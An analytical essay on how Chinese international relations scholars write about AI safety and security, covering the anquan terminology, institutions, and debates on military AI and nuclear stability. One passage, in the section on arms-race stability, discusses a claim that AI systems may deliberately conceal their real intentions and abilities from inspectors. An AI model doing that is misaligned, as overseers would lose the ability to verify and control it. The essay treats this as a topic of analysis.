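# How Chinese international relations scholars write about AI risk and security

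## Who writes about AI and security in China, and what they mean by "security"

International relations is the study of how states fight, bargain and make rules with one another. Chinese scholars in this field have published on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018. They write mostly about the field's traditional subjects: war and nuclear deterrence, the balance among great powers, propaganda, and the rules and institutions governments use to handle common problems. More recently, some have written about newer dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

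Readers in Europe and North America are more likely to know a different literature, on "AI safety". Researchers in Western laboratories, institutes and universities write most of it. They study accidents, misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Much of their work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two literatures overlap but come from different disciplines, and readers who expect one to look like the other will misread it. Much of the misreading arises because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both "safety" and "security".

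### Anquan

The word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety", protection from accidents, and "security", protection from adversaries. A document that Chinese AI experts presented in Paris in February 2025 includes the clause 确保人工智能技术应用安全、可控、可靠, which can be translated as "ensure that applications of AI are safe, controllable and reliable" or, just as faithfully, with "secure" in place of "safe". "Safe" makes the clause sound like advice to engineers to build systems that neither malfunction nor escape human control, while "secure" makes it sound like advice to a ministry to prevent foreign powers from sabotaging the systems or cutting off the supply.

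*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints the document in both languages. The clause comes just after a call for early warning of catastrophic risks, so "safe" is the better reading, and the English version uses it. Context can also favor "secure". Senior Party leaders used nearly the same formula for years, and in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) thinks they had national security and sovereign control over AI in mind more than the technical soundness of the systems. Even the Paris translators varied their wording. In a later paragraph, where the Chinese has anquan throughout, they switch from "AI safety" to "AI security research networks" within two sentences. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't settle the meaning.

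Zhao Xingyu, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, thinks the ambiguity of "anquan" causes real harm in engineering. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), Zhao (赵, 2026) borrows a distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. Suppose a self-driving car's developers have addressed every hazard they identified, but an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and alters how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who see only an "anquan problem" may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao's other example is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That one word marked the change of mission,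 but the usual Chinese translation of both "safety" and "security" is "anquan".

Zhao proposes that computer scientists and engineers keep anquan for safety and use 安保 (anbao) for security. Diplomats already use anbao for guarding people and premises. The Chinese embassy in Peru, for instance, has an anbao liaison arrangement with the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. The alternative 安防 (anfang) reminds people too much of cameras and door locks. Zhao concedes that the strongest objection is that laws, standards and textbooks have already established the older usage.

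International relations scholars generally manage with anquan and put another word in front of it. In a survey of the debate on military AI, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write of "technical anquan" when a weapon might fail and of "international anquan" when they mean relations between states. The commonest compounds are these:

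| Chinese | Pronunciation | Usual English | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 技术安全 | jishu anquan | technical safety | whether a system works without unintended harm |
| 功能安全 | gongneng anquan | functional safety | engineering standards against harm from faults |
| 网络安全 | wangluo anquan | cybersecurity | protection of networks and systems from attack |
| 国际安全 | guoji anquan | international security | war, arms races and stability among states |
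| 政治安全 | zhengzhi anquan | political security | the political system, the ruling party and the official ideology |
| 人工智能安全 | rengong zhineng anquan | AI safety, AI security, or both | depends on context |
| 安全化 | anquanhua | securitisation | presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures |

The last term, anquanhua (literally "anquan-isation"), comes from international relations theory and is usually a criticism. Su and Jia (苏 and 贾, 2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), warn that likening AI to nuclear technology will securitise it quickly and so hold back its development. A Chinese scholar can therefore support AI anquan and oppose AI anquanhua in the same article without contradiction.

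Officials use the word most broadly. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's own English translation. Sheehan translates the phrase more literally as "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Neither translation specifies which risks the Party had in mind, so Sheehan looked at the surrounding text. The clause follows food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity in a passage on public emergencies, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leadership meant large-scale dangers to the public.

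Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) warns against relying heavily on such passages. It cites technical standards that the internet regulator issued in the name of AI safety, where the first risk listed is violating "core socialist values", a matter of political security. Sheehan and Colville can both be right, since they read documents from different parts of the state. But that means readers can infer very little about a Chinese text's content from the term "AI anquan" in its title.

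### The institutions

Peking University's School of International Studies is one of the field's main centres and publishes one of its main journals. Qi Haotian's theory of why states cooperate on some AI risks and compete over others comes from the school.

Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, is better connected abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Su and Jia still cite her 2019 essay on AI and international relations, as do Zhu and colleagues. CISS does much of its work through what diplomats call track two, unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts. Its best-known partner is the Brookings Institution in Washington. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He has chaired an expert committee of the science ministry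 and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

In Shanghai the work is spread across more institutions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes on AI and relations among the great powers. The Fudan institute that lists her articles is a "key cooperative" policy research institute of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of International and Public Affairs, and Jia previously worked on the regulation of algorithms. Lu Chuanying has worked at Tongji University and at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government. In 2018 he and the American researcher John Mallery described AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping international rules and bodies with no single authority at the top. Su and Jia use the idea in their own argument.

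The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy in Beijing, has both international relations scholars and lawyers. One of the lawyers, Zhou Hui, has written an essay proposing that the State Council have the legal power to suspend AI development in extreme cases. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, summarised the essay in an issue of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, covering late 2025. The same issue includes a summary of an essay on AI and biological risk by Xiao Xi, dean of international and public affairs at Jilin University in the north-east.

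Military universities have their own specialists. Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology has written with colleagues on drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and on AI in relations between China and the United States. Civilian authors cite both pieces, so military and civilian scholars share a literature, at least in what they publish.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

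Some of these people are part of the newer China AI Safety and Development Association, which its leaders present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, where its experts presented the document with the ambiguous clause. Singer and colleagues worked out what the association was from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

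They found that the Chinese association is a coalition of existing bodies rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry. Its main task is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Several members test AI models, but the association itself does not appear to. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua.

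The association's relationship to the state is less clear. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues found such statements credible but could not establish which part of the government was behind it. They tentatively suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry. They suspect that the association's loose structure suits the Party, which does not have to choose among rival institutions. The English name puts safety before development and uses the word "association", while the Chinese name puts development first and uses "research network".

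International relations scholars use the association mainly as a platform, which they share with computer scientists such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu, the diplomat, was its most visible champion, although its website did not mention her. The association does not speak for the whole field or for the government. Singer and colleagues describe its members' concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position in a policy community that cares more about growth.

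### Journals, grants and limits

Most of the articles come from a small group of journals. Peking University publishes the bimonthly 国际政治研究 (Journal of International Studies), where Su and Jia's article appeared. Tsinghua publishes 国际政治科学 (Quarterly Journal of International Politics), where Fu's 2019 essay appeared, and the Academy of Social Sciences publishes 世界经济与政治 (World Economics and Politics). Other AI articles appeared in 国际安全研究 (Journal of International Security Studies) and 国际观察 (International Review). Zhu and colleagues published in a science policy journal, 中国科技论坛 (Forum on Science and Technology in China).

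当代世界 (Contemporary World) is a magazine of the Party's International Department that runs short pieces for policy readers. *International Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Cai 2024), for example, is six pages long. Journal articles can also be written with policy readers in mind, and much of the advice scholars give to ministries goes into internal reports that outsiders never see.

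Funding for this research comes largely from the state. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge funding from the National Social Science Fund, as do Su and Jia. An office under the Party's propaganda department runs the fund. The title of Zhu's grant, on AI's international security challenges and the evolution of norms, is close to the title of the article. From outside, the fund seems to influence what scholars study more than what they conclude, but scholars who want another grant have reason to consider both.

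Some articles go through peer review, which takes time. Su and Jia thank anonymous referees for their criticism. Zhu and colleagues submitted their manuscript in April 2022, and it was published in March 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, but the article doesn't mention chatbots. An older article may omit a risk simply because its authors finished writing too early to include it.

Political limits are the hardest to observe. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, which Singer and colleagues say keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Readers can only guess how this affects any one article. A scholar might not mention a Chinese weapons programme out of prudence, for lack of public information or from lack of interest.

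The articles are still some evidence of official thinking. Sheehan observes that academics make up most of the government's advisory bodies on AI and that company executives have less influence on policy than in the United States. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* likewise reads the commentary of leading intellectuals for clues to where policy may go. At least one such clue proved accurate. In 2021 the committee that Xue Lan chaired called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and in October 2023 Xi Jinping put the same principle into China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The committee may have persuaded the leadership, or both may have drawn on ideas already in circulation.

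In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts presented a report at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, and warned of dangers to human survival. But Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

A published article is good evidence that an argument is respectable in China and that people whom officials consult know about it, but weak evidence that any official agrees. Documents from standards bodies are closer to policy, though still short of a decision by the leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats one of these, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

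### How the arguments work

Some of this writing is purely conceptual. *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations* (2025), an essay from the Peking University journal, argues that the discipline should put human beings back at its centre by drawing on the classical virtues of benevolence (ren) and wisdom (zhi). It doesn't claim to be empirical, and no observation would count for or against it.

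Typologies are also common. An author sorts cases into types and explains each type by a few variables. Qi Haotian does this in *超越二元论* (2025) ("Beyond Dualism"), choosing "typical cases" to verify the framework and make it more useful for policy. Cases picked because they fit the framework can show what its categories mean, but testing it would require cases that were not picked for their fit. Qi does say that the article does not try to explain all relations between states on AI.

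A third habit is drawing historical analogies, especially with nuclear weapons. Su and Jia treat analogy as a mental shortcut that goes wrong when people match surface features and miss the deeper structure. Their argument relies on psychology and foreign policy studies, and most of their footnotes cite Western authors.

Chinese scholars also read American documents closely. To show that armies are slow to adopt AI, Zhu and colleagues cite the American approval process, in which it takes two weeks to file an application, six months to share the data and obtain permission, and another six to twelve months to persuade other departments. On nuclear command, they quote an American general and a Pentagon advisory board. China's armed forces get no comparable scrutiny in this literature. The United States publishes far more about its military than China does, so a scholar in Beijing who wants documents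 will end up with American ones, and criticising those carries less risk than criticising Chinese ones.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in the debate on AI and strategic stability argue from security theory and do little empirical research. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Hot Topics and Trends in Chinese AI Research"), a study of Chinese social science papers from 2017 to 2023, similarly faults work on AI for being mostly qualitative, with little analysis of data. It also shows that international relations accounts for only a small part of this work. Philosophy, management, education and law led the boom in AI papers, which began in 2018.

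### Choosing the right comparison

Zhu and colleagues survey a largely Western debate and cite mostly Western authors, so their complaint is not really about China. This matters because the obvious comparison, between Chinese international relations scholars and Western AI safety researchers, changes both the country and the discipline.

In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, reviews the field's research on AI and finds that it centres on four themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most of this research applies the discipline's existing concepts. Specialists in strategy, for example, add AI to existing theories of rivalry and see little need for new ones. They tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool that states use or as a force with its own logic, to which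 states can only adapt. Bode also identifies three newer lines of work that extend the existing frameworks. These examine what technology is, alternatives to the idea of an AI arms race, and who takes part in governing AI.

Chinese work fits fairly easily under the four main themes. It also draws on some of the same scholars. Bode cites Michael Horowitz, James Johnson, and Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, and so do Su and Jia. Bode describes a sceptical camp that doubts whether AI will transform war, and Zhu and colleagues set out much the same position, partly with American evidence.

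If a Chinese article on nuclear stability does not mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, the omission reflects what strategists write about and does not show that Chinese researchers are indifferent to the problem. A Western article on nuclear stability may well omit alignment too, and Chinese computer scientists do study it. Singer and colleagues mention a comprehensive Chinese survey of alignment methods and a benchmark that tests language models for catastrophic risks. To find a difference between countries, one has to compare Chinese strategists with Western strategists and Chinese engineers with Western engineers. Even that comparison is imperfect, since the strategists Bode reviews do not depend on a fund run by a ruling party's propaganda department.

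## Military AI and nuclear stability: the United States as benchmark and threat

Chinese writers on military AI constantly compare their country with the United States. Zeng Jinghan (2025) tried to measure this in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both 智能 ("intelligent", also half of the Chinese term for AI) and 军事 ("military") in the title. The search produced 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng reviewed every article and counted words with text-analysis software.

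Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and together they name it more often than all other countries combined. They usually argue that China must catch up. Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs" to close the gap. Zeng contrasts this with the popular fear in Washington that China has already won.

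The first article in the sample, by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, is about decision-support software. Qian noted how fast such software was developing in the United States and called for "some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone took up the subject until 2015. Zeng links the boom that followed to events abroad. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which Chinese strategists read as a plan to use AI and other new technology to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat a leading player of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. China published its national AI plan in July 2017.

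The most cited article in the sample is about the military uses of AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, explained elsewhere why the AI race worried him more than earlier ones. He thought an army that was behind in mechanization could buy newer equipment, and could gradually catch up in information technology, but might never recover from falling behind in AI because a war might come first.

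Hu was following Chinese military doctrine, which divides modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization (computers, networks and precision weapons) and intelligentization (智能化), which means rebuilding forces around AI. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, trace the word to the 2015 defence white paper, whose English version translated it as "smart". Xi Jinping told the armed forces in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, and the term "intelligentised warfare" appeared in the 2019 white paper. The armed forces have never published official guidance on what such a war would involve, and Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, thinks the vagueness is deliberate. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi described intelligentization as a rare chance for "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车), which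 implies that China cannot overtake its rival by ordinary means.

Li Hao and Du Yanbo dissented in 2022, warning that an army that based its reforms on a vague understanding of AI and a great deal of imagination would get "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found very little of this caution in the other articles.

The sample is biased, which limits how far the result generalises. Its authors are mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at military institutes, universities and companies. People who build or command weapons have some reason to describe the gap as wide, since that justifies a bigger budget. The title search also misses much of the international relations literature. It leaves out a 2022 article by Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting on AI and strategic stability, which falls within the period, and a 2020 article by Huang Zhong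 of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies on AI weapons and nuclear war, because neither title contains the word 军事 ("military"). Zeng's numbers therefore reflect how soldiers and engineers wrote about the United States, and they stop just as ChatGPT appeared. In a separate article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) finds that the chatbot's success set off new Chinese anxiety about losing ground.

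### Obstacles inside the Chinese military

Bresnick's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined what Chinese defence experts saw as the barriers to military AI in China. It covers 130 journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discuss barriers. Authors from the armed forces and their academies wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry researchers wrote another 16.

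Many of the complaints concern data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy noted that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades, so it had little combat data to train AI systems on, and that exercises are a poor substitute. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Many experts also distrusted AI itself, chiefly because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its output. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Authors from a Tsinghua laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers somewhat exaggerated.

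Open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career, so Bresnick had to infer perceived weaknesses from recommendations, treating a call for better sensors, for example, as a sign that present sensors are inadequate. This method is reasonable but probably overstates the number of perceived weaknesses, since engineers also recommend improving things that work well. The study also does not independently confirm Zeng's, because both draw on CNKI and cover 2020 to 2022.

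These findings, from articles published in 2020, are no longer a reliable guide to the Chinese military's strength. A CSET report of February 2026 examined thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024, and *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026) describes a rapid push to integrate AI into the armed forces. The requests show what the military wanted but not whether it got it. Still, their number indicates that the military has advanced since the 2020 articles.

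### Two kinds of stability

International relations scholars ask whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely. Their main concept is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and strike back, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack.

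Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (丁 and 江, 2025) apply the concept to American programmes in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability"). Ding works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang at Fudan University. They take their definitions from classical deterrence theory, which divides stability in two:

- *Crisis stability* depends on how strong the motive is to launch a nuclear strike first. If going first brings a clear advantage, crisis stability is low.
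- *Arms-race stability* depends on how strong the motive is to enlarge the arsenal. If one side's new weapons readily provoke the other into building more, arms-race stability is low.

Two states can have crisis stability without arms race stability. If both keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, neither gains by striking first, but each may keep adding warheads in response to the other's new ones.

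Ding and Jiang begin with an inventory of American military AI. Some of it is well supported, such as Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video, and University of Missouri research that trained a model to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. Their next claim, that AI is spreading from conventional into nuclear forces, has weaker support. They cite a 2018 Reuters report on secret work to predict missile launches, and the head of US Strategic Command, who expected AI to matter in the next nuclear command system. But they also include two items that, as they describe them, do not require AI: an upgrade to the system that transmits nuclear orders to Air Force units, which consisted of modern data storage and memory, and new warhead components that check codes and signals before the weapon unlocks. On the B-21 bomber, which is due in piloted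 and unpiloted versions, they write only that a nuclear strike without a crew cannot be ruled out.

### The temptation to strike first

The first threat to crisis stability is that AI might make an American first strike look winnable. Ding and Jiang see three changes working together. AI improves American weapons and the aircraft that carry them. Their example is the MQ-25A, an unpiloted tanker that has refuelled a fighter in flight, which extends the fighter's range. AI also improves surveillance, making Chinese missile bases and submarines easier to find. Finally, it strengthens missile defence, for which they cite Pathfinder, which uses machine learning to sort data from North American air defence sensors.

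A simple formula, which is not in their article, shows how the changes combine. The number of Chinese warheads that reach the United States after an American first strike is

*R = N × s × p*

where *N* is the number of warheads China starts with, *s* the share that survives the strike and *p* the share of survivors that gets through missile defences. Better surveillance and better strike weapons lower *s*, and better defences lower *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 warheads, that half survive and that four in five of those get through. Forty arrive. If AI cuts survival to one in five and penetration to one in two, ten arrive. Two moderate improvements have removed three-quarters of the retaliation.

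Ding and Jiang's argument holds only if an American president who would refuse to risk forty nuclear explosions in American cities might risk ten, even though ten would be the worst disaster in the country's history. They offer no evidence about how American leaders weigh such losses. They rely instead on a general theory from the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in which war becomes more likely when attack has the advantage over defence.

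Ding and Jiang also consider only one side's motive to strike first, though a state that fears losing its missiles has a motive to fire them early. Su and Yuan report this worry from the Chinese literature, and Huang (黄, 2020) applies it to small nuclear states that expect to lose a war against a more advanced enemy. Ding and Jiang mention China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first but don't discuss it further. Yet if American AI is as threatening as they believe, it makes that promise harder to keep.

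### A crisis that escalates

In the article's other path to nuclear war, no one plans to attack. American policy is to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person must confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Ding and Jiang think that person will come to depend on the machine. One reason they give is time, citing a team at Carnegie Mellon University that cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Another is that operators trust machines too readily, accepting a system's output without checking it and assuming that the old system's safety checks have carried over to the new one.

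They cite wartime evidence from Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Operators told journalists that they did little beyond approving its choices. They also point to defects in AI systems themselves. AI has very little data on nuclear crises to learn from, and it may not be able to tell a conventional operation from a nuclear one when the same facilities serve both. An enemy can feed it false signals, and its American developers may build in the assumption that China is hostile.

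Suppose that during a naval standoff in the western Pacific, China moves a brigade of mobile missiles out of its base, because missiles in a known location are easy to hit. The launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An American warning system, trained on thousands of exercises and no nuclear war, classifies the movement as preparation for a nuclear launch. Someone, perhaps a third country, has planted a false radar track that raises the system's confidence. It recommends destroying the launchers with conventional missiles within minutes. The officer on duty has watched the system perform correctly in every drill and has no time to ask for another satellite pass. The officer passes on the recommendation and the commander approves it, so a human has approved every step. In Beijing, the generals see a strike on launchers that may hold part of their nuclear deterrent, and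 they have to decide whether the rest will be attacked next.

The scenario's weakest assumption is that an officer would approve the strike without checking the AI's recommendation. Lavender's operators approved a long series of conventional targets and could treat each as routine, while a strike on nuclear-capable missiles would get far more attention from far more senior people. Huang recalls that both superpowers received false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and that people caught the errors by checking again and calling the other side. The scenario becomes likely only if AI removes the time for that check or the habit of making it. Ding and Jiang give good reasons to expect less time, but their evidence about habits comes from decisions with much lower stakes.

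Chinese and Western writers agree on most of the dangers of AI in the nuclear domain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists dangers that a growing number of studies associate with it, including miscalculation by machines, escalation that bypasses human checks, accidents, and speed. Ding and Jiang's list is nearly the same, but also includes built-in hostility towards China.

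### How American AI could feed an arms race

On arms-race stability, Ding and Jiang first argue that new American programmes force China to respond when it judges its existing forces inadequate against them. One response is to protect its second strike with missiles that are more mobile, better hidden and harder to intercept. They name the DF-41, an intercontinental missile with several warheads, and the DF-17, a hypersonic missile. The other response is to attack the systems that threaten China's deterrent, and here they list anti-submarine warfare, drones, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons. The United States will presumably respond in turn, creating a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack.

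The mechanism is plausible, but the missiles are poor evidence for it. The report Ding and Jiang cite on the DF-41 dates from November 2017 and describes a record of test flights. Project Maven began only that April, and seven months is too short a time to design an intercontinental missile. The DF-41 must therefore have been developed in response to older American capabilities, if it was a response to them at all. Ding and Jiang also include the DF-17 among platforms that might carry nuclear weapons, while the Xinhua report in their footnote calls it a conventional missile. An American analyst or algorithm would face the same ambiguity, which Ding and Jiang warn about in their account of escalation.

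Their next concern is private companies. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start and could limit its spread, but the most advanced AI work happens in companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI, which want to sell as much as possible as cheaply as possible. Arms control agreements work better with fewer participants, and for AI these include weapons manufacturers, internet companies and data firms. Little of this argument is specific to the United States. The Chinese military also draws on civilian technology under the policy of military-civil fusion, which Su and Yuan describe as central to the military's plans for AI.

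The last problem is secrecy. Ding and Jiang write that states arm against what they fear, and may overestimate the threat. The traditional remedies are to make one's intentions clear and to let the other side inspect the hardware. AI undermines both. A neural network is a "black box", and many AI systems serve both attack and defence, such as a drone that can watch a border or bomb it. Software is also harder to inspect than missile silos, because it can sit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre and may have changed by the time inspectors file their report.

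The point about inspection is strong, and it applies to every country with military AI. The point about intentions confuses two problems. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network produces a given output, but a rival wants to know what the American government intends to do with it, and governments could hide their intentions before neural networks existed. Ding and Jiang also make a technical mistake. They write that designers make systems "robust" and that such systems may therefore deliberately conceal their real intentions and abilities from inspectors. They take their definition of robustness from a survey of AI alignment by researchers at Peking University, where it means that a system keeps working reliably under varied conditions and hostile pressure. Deceiving inspectors is a different problem, which alignment researchers also study. Still, the footnote citing the survey suggests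 that some Chinese strategists read their engineering colleagues' work.

### What China should do

Ding and Jiang first recommend that China build up its own AI-enabled forces. They want new military theory, better chips and algorithms, and more AI in early warning, command and drones. They also hope that China can "overtake on the bend", the phrase General Liu used. Their recommendation repeats the argument of the catching-up literature in Zeng's sample, but adds a justification from deterrence theory.

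Ding and Jiang's second proposal is that China lead the writing of international rules. They argue that it should press for strict human supervision of AI in nuclear weapons systems and a ban on fully autonomous ones. It should also promote operating standards like those of other dangerous industries, with trained staff who take small accidents seriously. It could urge all nuclear states to give up launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. For arms-race stability, they recommend research into explaining and controlling AI, and rules that companies help to write. They say openly that a leading role would help China constrain American attempts at military supremacy, so the proposals serve Chinese interests as well as common ones.

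The third recommendation is cooperation with Washington. The two governments could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a principle their presidents endorsed in November 2024. They could also test military AI thoroughly before using it, improve their hotlines and announce sensitive operations in advance. Ding and Jiang also suggest regular unofficial talks and an agreement not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems. Several of these modest steps would work even if neither side could inspect the other's software.

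The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the analysis before it. Ding and Jiang expect AI in US early warning and command to suffer from too little training data, false signals and officers who trust the machine too much. But they expect China's use of AI in the same roles to bring more time for decisions, more accurate information and fewer mistakes, and conclude that it will improve crisis stability. Chinese systems would have just as little data on nuclear war and, on Bresnick's evidence, might have less data of any kind.

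One could consistently hold that AI in early warning may be stabilising, if better warning on both sides gives both governments more time, while AI that finds the other side's missiles is not. Su and Yuan report the claim about early warning as one side of the existing debate in the West and in China. But to hold both views, Ding and Jiang would have to drop their objection to some of the American programmes on their list, perhaps including Pathfinder.

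### Can AI find the missiles?

Much of the article depends on the claim that AI will expose China's hidden nuclear forces. Huang takes this fear from the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2017 that new technology was eroding the protection states get from hardening and hiding their missiles. Ding and Jiang cite a 2015 American article for the claim that stealth drones can drop sensors near mobile missiles to map their patrols. That 2015 article appeared two years before Project Maven, so some of what Ding and Jiang attribute to AI is older surveillance technology, which AI may now make more useful.

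Su and Yuan, who compiled an annotated bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, found Chinese experts divided over whether AI could undermine a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The pessimists think AI will let an advanced country find and destroy mobile launchers, perhaps even with conventional weapons. The sceptics reply that this is much harder in practice than in theory. They argue that the data are limited, that enough weapons will survive for the foreseeable future, and that AI does little to stop a missile in flight. They see no motive for a major power to strike first, since none could escape retaliation. One sceptic concludes that AI matters mainly for conventional war.

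The camps disagree about what currently limits the search for missiles and how well the side hiding them can respond. AI could help enormously if the Americans already collect enough images but lack the analysts to go through them. If satellites and drones are not overhead when a launcher moves, though, there are no images of the move for AI to analyze. Some of the Chinese authors in the bibliography expect armies to disguise their launchers and corrupt the data on which the other side trains its systems.

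The camps also differ over how much has to change before stability suffers. The sceptics argue that retaliation deters as long as some of it is certain to arrive. One of the pessimists replies that AI can harm stability by weakening the credibility of the second strike, even without destroying it. A government that suspects its missiles are visible may build more of them or put them on higher alert. That reply preserves much of Ding and Jiang's argument, especially on arms racing, since China might expand its arsenal in response to a capability the United States doesn't have. It gives less support to the claim that Washington will be tempted to attack, because an attacker needs more than a suspicion that it can find the missiles.

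Su and Yuan found close to a consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some officers that AI should only assist in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision. In 2023 this view was still unofficial. China's 2021 position paper on military AI asked for human control of weapons but did not mention nuclear command.

### A wider model of stability

Ding and Jiang chose the narrow, nuclear definition of stability, though they knew of a broader one. They credit Cai and Dai's *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability* (2022) with dividing theories of stability into three types. "Classical" theories cover nuclear forces. "Military" theories add newer weapons, such as cyber and space weapons. "Composite" theories add non-military conditions, including trade, political trust, contacts between the two societies, crisis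 management and the international environment. Cai and Dai modelled the paths by which AI affects stability in this composite sense.

How stability is defined affects how much damage AI appears to do to it. In a composite account, AI can do damage without affecting any missiles, for instance if a dispute over chips destroys trust or cuts trade that gave both sides a reason for restraint. It can also do less damage than the military facts suggest, if hotlines and trade offset the military effects. Ding and Jiang leave out such offsetting factors, which may be one reason that nearly every effect they describe is destabilising. They object that the composite framework is loose and that nearly all the studies which use it still include nuclear weapons in the model. The objection has some force, because when everything from student exchanges to submarines counts towards stability, almost any outcome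 will fit the theory afterwards. Their own account is easier to prove wrong, since they predict that better American surveillance will be followed by Chinese efforts to hide, move or multiply missiles.

Cai has since widened the subject further with Zhang in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (2025), which studies how countries other than the great powers use military AI to gain room for manoeuvre, and how that changes stability among the great powers. Ding and Jiang's article treats such countries mainly as an audience for Chinese proposals.

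### The missing Chinese programmes

Ding and Jiang hardly mention China's own military AI, and they present Chinese weapons as countermeasures to American ones. This is a common pattern. Liu and Li (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, had already written in the same journal that American military AI would push other countries into similar changes and weaken nuclear deterrence, and that China should watch closely and prepare.

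A fuller account could have drawn on published work about Chinese military AI. Bresnick cites earlier research on Chinese purchases of AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare and target recognition, and reports that China's armed forces are developing neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic gliders. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in AI for nuclear command, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons. According to one Chinese text in Su and Yuan's bibliography, more autonomous nuclear launchers are technically achievable, and the obstacles are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust.

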